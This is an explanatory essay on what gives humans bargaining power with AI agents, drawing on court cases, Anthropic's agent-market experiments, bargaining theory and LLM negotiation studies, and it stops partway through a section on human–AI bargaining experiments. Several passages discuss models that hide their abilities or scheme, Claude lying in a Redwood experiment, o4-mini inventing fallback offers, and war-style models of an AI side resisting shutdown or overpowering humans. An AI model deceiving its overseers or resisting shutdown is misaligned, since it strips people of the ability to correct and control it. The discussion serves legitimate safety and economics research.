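# What gives humans bargaining power with AI agents

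## Who bargains with AI agents, and what happens if no deal is reached

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get an agreement on terms that favour it. Much of it depends on what happens if the talks fail, because a party that would lose little by walking away can hold out for more. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines with little supervision. Companies now use agents to shop, haggle with suppliers and do parts of office work. Economists and AI safety researchers have started to ask what people could withhold from the agents, or from the firms that own them, if the two sides wanted different things.

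A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, is a small example of a failed bargain. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose agent can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon objected to the agent, citing security risks, and said Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep shoppers' agents out because they do not look at advertisements. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026), and Amazon sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using the agent on Amazon's site. On 4 August an appeals court overturned the ban. It found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under a federal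 computer-hacking law, because the people who "accessed" the site were Perplexity's users, not Perplexity. In September the court left that ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Under the March order, Perplexity could not use its shopping agent at Amazon without a deal. Since August, it has had access without Amazon's consent, but it may still lose the lawsuit because the appeals court ruled only on the temporary ban. Without a deal, Amazon is left with the lawsuit and with customers whose software skips the advertising. Perplexity's position improved a great deal between March and August without either company conceding anything, because the court changed what each would have without an agreement. The bargain was between the two companies, and the agent had no stake in it because it owned nothing and was not a party.

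### The basic terms

In economics, the disagreement point, or threat point, is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if bargaining fails. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents based on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. One of the items was a broken folding bike. The disagreement point for that sale was that the owner kept the bike and the buyer kept the money. The agents closed 186 deals on more than 500 listed items, so most listings ended at the disagreement point.

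The surplus is what the parties gain by agreeing, compared with making no deal. If the owner would have sold the bike for as little as $20 and the buyer would have paid up to $90, the surplus is $70, and the price determines how they split it.

An outside option is something a party can leave the negotiation to take, such as a deal with another partner. In one run of the same market, the seller's agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers wanted it, and it sold for $65. In another run, a weaker agent asked $40 and came down to $35. A seller can leave one bidder for another, but if there is only one bidder, the seller's only alternative to a deal is to keep the ruby. People often call both outside options and disagreement points "fallbacks", which is harmless in everyday talk, but the two can affect the price in different ways.

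Leverage is the ability to change the terms of a deal by withholding something or by worsening the other side's fallback. Walmart's contracts let it drop a supplier immediately and without cause. When it tested a negotiating chatbot on its smaller suppliers, it offered to replace that right with 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice in return for concessions, according to *how walmart automated supplier* (2022). The clause had given Walmart leverage by worsening every supplier's fallback.

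Negotiating skill matters separately from leverage. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, sold the folding bike for $65, while Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. In both cases, the owner could keep the bike and the buyer could keep the money, so it is hard to attribute the $27 difference to leverage. One sale is weak evidence, but across the items that Opus sold in one run and Haiku in another, Anthropic found that Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. People can therefore do badly against a capable agent even when they have a good alternative to a deal. Either stronger leverage or a better negotiator of their own would help them.

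### Three different settings

"Bargaining with AI" can mean at least three things, and arguments about one of them often slide into another.

The most familiar case is a person or firm facing an agent that negotiates for somebody else. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as systems that act in digital environments "to achieve goals on behalf of human principals", meaning the people or firms whose interests the agent is supposed to serve. Walmart's chatbot, built by Pactum AI, is an early example. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, of which 89 took part, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. The rest presumably kept their existing contracts, including the terms that allowed immediate termination. Pactum has since claimed deals with 68% of suppliers and average savings of 3% for Walmart, according to a Pactum press release cited in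 PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Firms differ in how much they let the agent settle alone. Walmart lets AI agree replenishment terms for low-cost, frequently bought goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person signs off the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

Consumers have also begun to use agents to bargain with companies. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes a Meta assistant that offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to talk customers out of leaving. The agent's only leverage was the columnist's freedom to cancel or to move to the cheaper plan the agent had already found.

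The fallback if no deal is reached belongs to the principal, and the agent can use it well or badly. Delegation itself sometimes helps the principal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws a parallel with Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that a party can gain by having an agent with different incentives bargain for it. If a buyer's agent has no authority to go above $50, the seller can't persuade it to pay $60. But agents also know their principals imperfectly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which employees' agents traded books, each agent chatted with its person for five minutes and then ranked books for them. Its ranking matched the person's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic reasonably thought this was surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent this unsure of what its principal wants may also misjudge when to walk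 away.

A developer is in a different position when it bargains with its own model, which it suspects is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not want. The developer might want the model to admit that it has been hiding its abilities, or to report on another copy's behaviour. Some researchers propose offering the model money or computing time in return. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* sets out the case for such deals, which rests on a guess that a model strong enough to try to seize power, but not strong enough to be sure of success, might do better by taking a deal than by making the attempt.

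Researchers have tried bargaining with AI models in experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money they had promised. But a plain offer to pass its objections to Fish changed Claude's behaviour at least as much as the money did, so it would be a stretch to say that the researchers had found something the model wanted and could bargain over it.

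There are other reasons to doubt that deals with AI models would work. Nobody knows whether a promise made to one running copy of a model binds the others. Developers also routinely mislead models, because many safety tests put them in made-up situations without telling them. A model with that history has reason to distrust a genuine offer. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its part later. A bounty for evidence of past scheming could even give a model a reason to scheme and save the evidence. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, gives what seems the best reply to the objection that bargaining with a model is make-believe. She thinks it does not matter whether a model has any inner experience, so long as its behaviour responds to what people offer. Experiments can test whether it does, but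 few have been done so far.

The most conjectural setting, which also raises the largest questions, is one in which whole societies face many agents that run firms, infrastructure or other assets with little supervision. Theorists usually simplify it into a human side and an AI side, though each may be many parties with different aims. Nothing like it exists. The closest small-scale example is the office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which a version of Claude ran by itself. In its first phase the shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Models have improved quickly since then, so those losses are weak evidence of what agents can manage now. Ordinary companies are a better guide to how much agents have taken over. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced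 hiring, and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the technology. The interviewees were customers describing their experience to a supplier, so they don't represent the whole economy. Still, even these keen adopters are at the stage of changing people's jobs around the agents, and are far from having agents run the firm.

### Why ownership matters, and why it may not settle the question

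AI systems are legally property today, so they cannot own the proceeds of a deal or sue when the other side breaks one. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* notes that the French civil code lets one person give another a mandate to act in their name, but an AI agent is not a person. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Meanwhile, the companies are writing their own rules. The Financial Times reported, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for a client while still honouring fair outcomes.

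Much of what people call AI's leverage therefore belongs, for now, to the companies behind the systems, or to states where they control access. A supplier that negotiates with Walmart's chatbot, for example, is bargaining with Walmart. In the book-trading experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. According to Clubic, telling an agent to be ruthless instead of cooperative raised its score for how well the result suited its user by 0.02 points, while running it on Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12. Users write the instructions, but the developer decides which models exist, who may use them and at what price. People may not notice when a weaker model gets them a worse deal. In the earlier market, participants rated deals struck by Haiku about as fair as those struck by Opus (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale), although the people Haiku represented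 had done worse.

One reason to discuss models with their own aims, or economies full of loosely supervised agents, is that owning an AI system gives someone the legal right to give it orders but doesn't ensure that it follows them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Transformer that treating AIs as property leaves a model that has its own aims with no cooperative way to pursue them, and so pushes it towards force. He would give AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to hold property and make contracts. His argument requires models to have reasonably stable aims, which researchers dispute. Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce, but that deals could go ahead without them.

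A second reason does not depend on what AIs want. Owners give up supervision in small, sensible steps. The agent first drafts offers, then sends them, and eventually nobody checks them. An owner who can no longer run the business without its agents still legally owns them but has a poor fallback, so whoever supplies the agents can charge more. Pan also warns that training models today to refuse every deal, even from trusted people inside the company, could lastingly reduce the chance of making one later. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate models that they have deceived for a safety test. If credibility takes years to build, developers have to start before they have proof that they will need it.

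### What people can withhold

Humans have much that they can withhold. They own and operate the power stations and data centres that AI systems run on and the factories that make the chips, and they can shut the systems down. They do work that machines cannot yet do, buy what firms sell, and own the assets that firms earn from. They also make the law and staff the courts that enforce it. They can refuse to accept an authority as legitimate, meaning that it has a right to be obeyed, which leaves it to rule by force or payment.

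The value of a source of leverage in a bargain depends on who holds it, how soon withholding it hurts the other side, what the holder loses by withholding it, and what would end it. Amazon's attempt to keep agents out of its shop is an example. Amazon alone held that leverage, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else before using it. The block would have hurt at once, because an agent that isn't allowed to log in can't buy anything. Amazon would have lost whatever those agents' users would have spent there. An appeals court's reading of a single statute ended that leverage, at least for now.

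Billions of people can bargain by withholding their work, but a worker who stays home alone loses pay and changes nothing. Withholding work might harm the other side within hours at a power station, but only after months in a design office. This leverage can end without a court ruling. It shrinks with every job that an employer finds it can leave unfilled, and it would disappear once AI systems could keep themselves running without people.

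## How disagreement points and outside options divide the gains

How much people lose when a source of leverage shrinks depends on how fallbacks affect each side's share of a deal. Economists used to doubt that they could predict those shares. According to the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists tended to attribute the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability". The mathematician John Nash then showed how to get a definite answer from the parties' preferences and what each would have without a deal.

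### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. He measured each person's gain in utility, a number that records how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, including gambles between outcomes. He set both utilities to zero at the point where the two don't cooperate, so that every possible deal becomes a pair of gains. Nash wanted a rule that would pick one pair from any set of possible deals, and he required four things of it:

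- The parties waste nothing. The rule never picks a deal if another would make both of them better off.
- If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain the same amount. Nash used this condition to express equal bargaining skill.
- Units don't matter. Rescaling one person's utility, like switching from metres to feet, leaves the deal unchanged.
- Deals that the parties would have passed over anyway don't matter. If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they still pick it after someone strikes other deals off the list.

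The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. To prove this, Nash rescaled the utilities so that this deal gives each person a gain of 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could toss a weighted coin between it and the (1, 1) deal and get a product above 1. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which (1, 1) is the only deal that gives equal gains and wastes nothing. Removing the extra deals doesn't change the answer, so (1, 1) is also the answer for the original set.

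In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, which is higher than for any other swap.

Money makes the rule simpler. If the parties can pay each other, and each values every extra dollar equally, they end up with the same money profit. Write S for the total they can produce together, dH for what the human side gets without a deal, and dA for what the AI side gets. The surplus is S − dH − dA. The human side receives its fallback plus half the surplus, which comes to

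(S + dH − dA)/2.

Suppose S is $100, and without a deal people would have $20 and the AI side $10. The surplus is $70, and an even split gives people $20 + $35 = $55. Now suppose the AI side finds a way to make $50 by itself. People's own abilities and the total haven't changed, but their share falls to $35. If their fallback also drops to $5, perhaps because they have forgotten how to do the work without machines, they get $27.50. Each dollar added to one side's fallback shifts 50 cents of the total to it from the other side.

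The even split of the surplus has some logic apart from fairness. The intuition, according to Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, is that whoever has the bigger share would lose more if talks broke down and so has less reason to be tough.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) questioned Nash's conditions in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. They started from a different set and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The formula above holds under either rule when both sides value money in proportion to its amount, because both rules include the no-waste and equal-treatment conditions, which are enough to produce an even split of the surplus.

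The two rules give different splits when one side is more cautious than the other. Suppose neither side has any fallback, the AI side's utility rises in proportion to money, and people's utility rises only with its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Nash's rule gives people 33 of the 100, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them 38. Under either rule, people bargaining over their livelihood get less than they would against the same opponent if they were less cautious.

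If the AI side is a company that owns agents, profit is a fair measure of what it wants. What counts as a gain for a model with its own aims is much less clear. The formula still shows which way a change in either side's fallback moves the deal, but its exact figures are less reliable.

### Threats that change the fallbacks

In Nash's 1950 model, the worst either party can do to the other is refuse to deal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Before they negotiate, each side announces what it will do if the talks fail, and it must then carry that out. The two threats together set the disagreement point, and the parties divide the surplus as in the 1950 model.

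When people have a fallback of 20 and the AI side has 50, people get 35. Suppose people now threaten to shut down the AI side's machines if there is no deal. The shutdown would cut the AI side's fallback from 50 to 10, and people's from 20 to 5 because they use the same machines. People's share rises to (100 + 5 − 10)/2 = 47.5. A milder shutdown that took 10 from the AI side's fallback and 15 from people's would lower people's share to 32.5. Only the gap between the two fallbacks matters, so a threat raises one side's share when it lowers the other side's fallback by more than its own.

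The AI side can make threats too. If it could wipe out people's fallback of 20 while losing only 5 itself, people's share would fall from 35 to 27.5. Any change in threats that improves one side's share reduces the other's, so the contest over threats is strictly competitive. Nash proved that it has an equilibrium, a pair of threats from which neither side gains by switching, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement. The threats determine the terms of that agreement even though nobody carries them out.

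All of this requires the parties to keep their word. If talks failed in the shutdown example, people would get 20 by leaving the machines running and 5 by switching them off, so they would leave them running. An AI side that expected this would ignore the threat and offer 35. A threat is credible if the threatener would still want to carry it out when the time comes, or could not avoid doing so. Binmore and colleagues describe how game theorists model this by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that each party would still want to follow at every point the game might reach.

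People could make the shutdown threat credible by binding themselves beforehand, for example with a law that requires shutdown and that no official can waive. The threat would be credible without such a law if they expected to do worse with the machines on than off. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the classic account of commitment in bargaining, gave many examples of how hard it is for people to bind themselves.

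*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. Further training could lock in how a system bargains, and interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a model's internal workings, could let the other side check it. In DiGiovanni's model, each agent commits to a program that takes in information about the other's program, then determines what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. The model covers AIs that bargain with each other and assumes that every commitment is fully credible. If such a system bargained with people who could not bind themselves, it could choose whichever threat lowered their share most, while they could credibly threaten only what they would later want to do anyway. That is conjecture about future systems, but it is a reason to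 set up human commitments, such as shutdown laws, before anyone needs them.

The power to commit can also ruin a deal. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and Bob locks in a demand for 70%. The demands are incompatible, so each does whatever they had planned in case negotiations failed. In an earlier model by the economist Vincent Crawford, summarised by Binmore and colleagues, parties could back down from a commitment but did not know in advance how large the penalty would be. Some negotiations still ended in deadlock, and raising the penalty did not necessarily make deadlock rarer.

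### When waiting and walking away matter

A party that can't commit to anything may still do well if it is patient. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out the effect of patience in 1982. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to split $100, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar received next round is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

The side making the proposal gets a share x. If the other side refuses, it makes the next proposal and gets x itself one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer exactly δx and keeps x = 100 − δx, so x = 100/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the other side accepts 47.4 at once. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the advantage of going first disappears, leaving an even split.

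The split stays even only if both sides are equally patient. If people discount the future at 10% a year and the AI side at 5%, then with very short bargaining rounds people get a third of the total and the AI side gets two thirds. A worker without savings is impatient in this sense, and so is a data centre owner with loan payments due. It is hard to say in general which side would be more impatient.

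Small differences in the two sides' costs of delay can matter a great deal if delay has a fixed cost, such as a daily fee, instead of shrinking the total in proportion. The side with the lower cost takes everything if it makes the first offer. If the side with the higher cost goes first, it keeps only an amount equal to its opponent's cost for one round. Few real negotiations are likely to be so lopsided, but the example is a reason not to rely much on a precise prediction from any one set of rules.

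Rubinstein's approach also helps to determine which fallback belongs in Nash's formula. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons why parties settle. They may dislike waiting, or they may fear that something will break off the talks. In both cases, with the right disagreement point, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the motive to settle becomes very small. If the parties settle because they dislike waiting, the disagreement point is what each side gets while the dispute goes on. In a strike, that is what the workers live on and what the firm earns until the strike ends. If they settle because they fear an accidental breakdown, the disagreement point is what each would have after the breakdown.

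Unlike a disagreement point, an outside option has no effect unless it beats the share its holder would get anyway. Suppose the two sides would split 100 evenly, and people could leave to take another deal worth 30. They would lose 20 by leaving, so their threat to leave isn't credible, and the AI side still offers 50. If the other deal is worth 60, they would leave, so the AI side has to offer 60 but has no reason to offer more. Binmore proved a version of this principle with Avner Shaked and John Sutton, and the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues states it in general form. If each side's option beats its share, the two don't reach a deal.

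A company that rents AI agents might face both kinds of fallback in a dispute over fees. Its own staff might be able to keep some of the work going while the argument lasts. It might also be able to sign with a rival supplier, which would end the talks. Assume the agents' owner earns nothing from the arrangement until the dispute is over. The company's share of the 100 is then:

| The company's fallback | Worth 30 | Worth 60 |
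|---|---|---|
| Work its own staff can do during the dispute | 65 | 80 |
| A rival supplier it could switch to | 50 | 60 |

Keeping staff who can do the work is therefore worth more in the negotiation than a rival offer of the same value. But the figures don't include the cost of paying those staff when they aren't needed.

Minor changes to the rules can overturn the outside-option result, which applies when a party must hear one more offer before it can leave. Shaked found that if a party can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick telephone deal, there are several possible outcomes, and in some of them the threat to leave works. Hidden information can also undermine the result. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren models a seller who can sell elsewhere at any time. A buyer who places a low value on the good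 would normally show this by responding slowly, but cannot do so if the seller may leave in the meantime. Buyers who place a high value on it then become less willing to accept at once, and having the option leaves the seller worse off. Experiments with human and AI negotiators, discussed later, are a better guide than the models to how much outside options matter in practice.

### Essential and replaceable inputs

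An essential input is one that production can't continue without, however much there is of everything else. Suppose people own the only power plant that can supply a data centre, and the two together produce 100 a day. If they don't reach a deal, the data centre has no electricity and the plant has no customer. Both fallbacks are zero, so people get 50. They would get 50 even if electricity were a small part of the data centre's running costs.

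Now suppose the AI side can buy generators that would supply the same power for 8 a day. It would never pay people more than 8 for the power plant's electricity, even though the plant supplies as much as before, because it could buy the generators and keep 92. People get 8 if installing the generators means abandoning the talks. They get only 4 if the generators can already run during the dispute, because the AI side then has a disagreement payoff of 92.

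The same thing can happen to a worker. In an exercise from lecture slides by Miklánek, a worker produces €30 an hour for a firm and could earn €10 elsewhere. The firm could instead hire someone less able, who produces €15 and accepts €5, leaving the firm €10. Nash's formula gives the worker a wage of €15. If the replacement improves and produces €20 for the same €5, the worker's wage falls to €12.50. At €25 it falls to €10, which is no more than the worker could earn elsewhere. The replacement could equally be an AI agent. The wage falls even though the worker is just as productive, and the firm doesn't have to hire the replacement for this to happen.

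An input can be essential even when each of its owners is replaceable. Binmore and colleagues discuss a market with one seller, one item and two buyers who each value the item at 1. The core, a standard concept in game theory, rules out any split that a subgroup could improve on by dealing among themselves. Under the core, the price is 1 and the seller takes the whole gain, because either buyer would outbid the other at any lower price. If instead two power companies compete to supply one data centre that needs only one of them, the data centre takes the whole gain, although it can't run without electricity. Some game theorists use the Shapley value instead, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the group could form. It gives the single seller two thirds of the gain and each buyer a sixth. Under both concepts, a party does better when the others have to compete for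 it. The power companies could regain their leverage by bargaining together, but competition law may forbid that.

### Leverage that is about to shrink

Because generators take time to install, a power plant may be essential this year but replaceable in three years. An owner who expects this has a reason to use their leverage early, which can cause a conflict that neither side wants. The best-developed account of this problem comes from research on war.

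In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever fight, since war is risky and destructive. Suppose people and an AI side dispute something worth 100, fighting would destroy 10% of it, and people would win 70% of the rest. Fighting gives people 63 and the AI side 27. Any peaceful split that gives people between 63 and 73 is better for both. Fearon showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. He found essentially two reasons rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They might hide what they know about their own strength, or they might not be able to trust each other to keep the settlement.

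*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of broken trust to large, rapid shifts in power. "Fighting" can be read as any costly step a party takes to lock in a share. Powell's examples include coups and civil wars. In a dispute with AI systems, the step might be permanently dismantling them.

Suppose there is 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the AI side makes the offers. If people fight now, they destroy 10% of both years' total and win 70% of the remaining 180, which is 126. The AI side gets 54. If people wait, their strength collapses, and by next year they could win only 10% of the 90 left after a fight, or 9. The AI side will then offer them only 9. The most it can give them this year is the whole 100, so a peaceful deal is worth at most 109 to them. That is less than the 126 they get by fighting now, so they fight.

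A split over the two years of 135 for people and 65 for the AI side would be better for both than fighting. But the AI side would have to hand over at least 35 next year, when people could no longer make it give up more than 9. People would therefore be right not to rely on a promise of the 35, even if the AI side sincerely wanted to make it today.

It makes little difference who makes the offers. If people made next year's offer, the AI side could still win 81 by fighting, so people could keep at most 19. Their total would be 119, less than 126. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. Here, the amount the AI side can secure by fighting rises by 27, from 54 to 81, which is more than the surplus of 20 that fighting would destroy.

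Any one of three changes would prevent the fight. If people could still expect to win 30% next year, a peaceful deal could give them up to 127. If fighting destroyed 25% of the total, people would get only 105 from fighting, while peace could bring them 107.5. And if a court, or some technical device the AI side couldn't undo, could enforce a payment of 35 next year, the split of 135 to 65 would hold. So people who are losing leverage should want to lose it slowly, and an AI side that expects to gain power has its own reason to look for ways to bind itself.

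In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, power depends on how much territory each state holds, so every concession weakens the state that makes it. As long as small concessions cause only small shifts in power, the two states never fight. The rising state keeps demanding the most that the other will give up without fighting. People who hand control to AI agents in small steps could likewise end up with very little, without resistance ever being worthwhile. Powell adds that war can break out if power jumps at some point, for example when a mountain pass changes hands. Power might jump in this way when AI systems become able to keep running without people.

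A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, because a side that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. If fighting destroys 10% of the total, and striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points, no division exists that both sides would prefer to attacking immediately. People and an AI system might be in this position if, by waiting, the people could lose the ability to shut the system down and the system could lose the ability to resist.

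In these examples, a fight settles the matter only because the model assumes it does, which is a weakness of the theory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing versions of the commitment problem fail a standard test for theories of war, which is to explain both how war begins and how peace returns. If an AI developer can rebuild in a year whatever people shut down, the shutdown doesn't settle the matter. People would go through the conflict and then face the same shift in power again, so they have less reason to start one than we would conclude from the numbers above.

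### Hidden payoffs and divided parties

Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully aware of what the other wants. Anthropic's trading experiments cast doubt on equal skill, since the stronger model got better prices for the same goods. Economists can account for unequal skill by splitting the surplus unevenly. If the worker in Miklánek's exercise had twice the firm's bargaining power, the worker would get two thirds of the €10 surplus, for a wage of about €16.70 instead of €15.

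Parties who don't know each other's fallbacks may fail to agree even when they trust each other. Suppose people and the AI side are dividing 100, and the AI side has no fallback and can make one final offer. It believes there is a 60% chance that people's fallback is 20 and a 40% chance that it is 60. People would accept an offer of 60 in either case, which would leave the AI side 40. An offer of 20 would leave it 80 if people accept, which is worth 48 on average. It therefore makes the low offer, and the talks fail 40% of the time. People with a good fallback would like to prove that they have one, but people with a poor fallback benefit from making the same claim. A city that has run its hospitals for a week without AI agents is more convincing than one that says it could. A long dispute can also reveal hidden information. Fearon noticed that after a few years of civil war both sides usually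 know each other's strength well, which is partly why Powell looked for explanations of war that don't depend on ignorance.

The models also treat each side as one party with one set of aims. Powell describes wars that result from struggles between factions inside a state and would not happen if the state acted as a unit. With more than two parties, the models may not predict any particular split. Shaked studied a version of Rubinstein's game in which three players take turns proposing, and both of the others must accept. If a dollar next round is worth at least 50 cents now, any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives a single player everything. A power company, a government and an AI developer would be in a similar game if each could veto a data centre. Predicting the split would require knowing both their fallbacks and what each expected the others to accept.

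## Whether AI negotiators respond to leverage in experiments

If the theory is right, a negotiator whose fallback improves should get a better deal. Economists tested this with people long before anyone tested it with language models, and found that people use their leverage, but less fully than the formulas imply.

### How far people use their leverage

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the claim that an outside option matters only if its holder would take it. Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, so even a poor alternative raised its holder's predicted share. For the earlier example of an alternative worth 30 out of 100, that method predicts a share of 65, while analysing the bargaining move by move predicts 50. The agreements people reached in the experiment fit the move-by-move prediction better,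 so they apparently conceded little to prevent a departure that would have hurt the person leaving.

In a later experiment, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Munighan (1993) varied outside options along with the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would be cut off, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, people's behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

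Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would receive if they made no deal. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich call a recurring puzzle in such experiments. It would therefore be unfair to expect an AI model to match the theory exactly, but a reasonable test is whether the share it negotiates rises and falls with its disagreement payoff.

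### Telling a model that it is strong or weak

The most direct test of this kind on language models is a simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), in which the same model played both buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, leaving a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Human pairs in an earlier study of the same sale typically settled at $230,000, an even split. The researchers ran 100 sales with each of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Sellers run by three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

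The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one side strong or weak. A strong seller had a lot of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak seller wanted to sell "come what may" in a recession. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, a small flat and no other leads. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
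|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A model that used its leverage would sell for more, or buy for less, from a strong position than from a weak one. Only GPT-4.1-mini did so, and only as a buyer. When the researchers left out the description of the house and the local prices, GPT-4.1-nano paid less as a strong buyer than as a weak one ($231,000 against $235,000), while the other three models settled at or near $225,000 whatever their position. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage, and that their ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models".

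The experiment's design makes the first conclusion less certain. The instructions changed the story but not the limits, so strong and weak sellers had the same $225,000 minimum. If those limits are the true fallbacks, Nash's formula gives $230,000 in every case, and a model that relied on the numbers would have reason to ignore much of the story. Time pressure should still have mattered, but each side's instructions described only its own circumstances, so a desperate seller could bargain well by opening high and hiding the desperation. o4-mini's results are harder to explain this way, because its sellers got $8,700 less when they were strong. The strong and weak buyers' instructions also named $225,000 as their target price, which may explain why so many opened there. The human pairs bargained only in the ordinary version of the sale, so nobody knows how much the same stories would have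 affected people.

Some of the models also bluffed about their fallbacks. o4-mini made up an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Because o4-mini failed to profit from real alternatives, its bluffing looks more like copying the way people haggle than working out what an alternative is worth.

### Whether better models do better

The second conclusion rests on four small models, none of them OpenAI's strongest even in 2025. Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models negotiate supply-chain contracts with each other, each holding private information, and compared them with an idealised negotiator that updates its beliefs rationally. More capable models captured more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left a party worse off than no deal. This fits Anthropic's office market,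 where Opus got better prices than Haiku for the same goods.

At a minimum, using leverage requires a negotiator to know its fallback and refuse any deal that is worse. A model could do that and still fail to use a strong position to get better terms. So these results undercut the claim that negotiating ability does not improve, but they don't show whether sensitivity to leverage improves with it.

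A cleaner test would change how much money a model gets by walking away and keep the rest of its instructions the same. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, has most of what such a test needs. It gives each party a value for its best outside option, looks for deals that beat that value for everyone, and includes data from human negotiators and matches between different models.

### People against GPT-5.4

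No person bargained with a machine in the house sale. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 students at the University of Osaka to divide 100 points over up to three stages. The first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player rejects that, the first player makes a final offer. If the second player rejects the final offer, both get nothing. Each delay reduces the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%, so the first player has more leverage.

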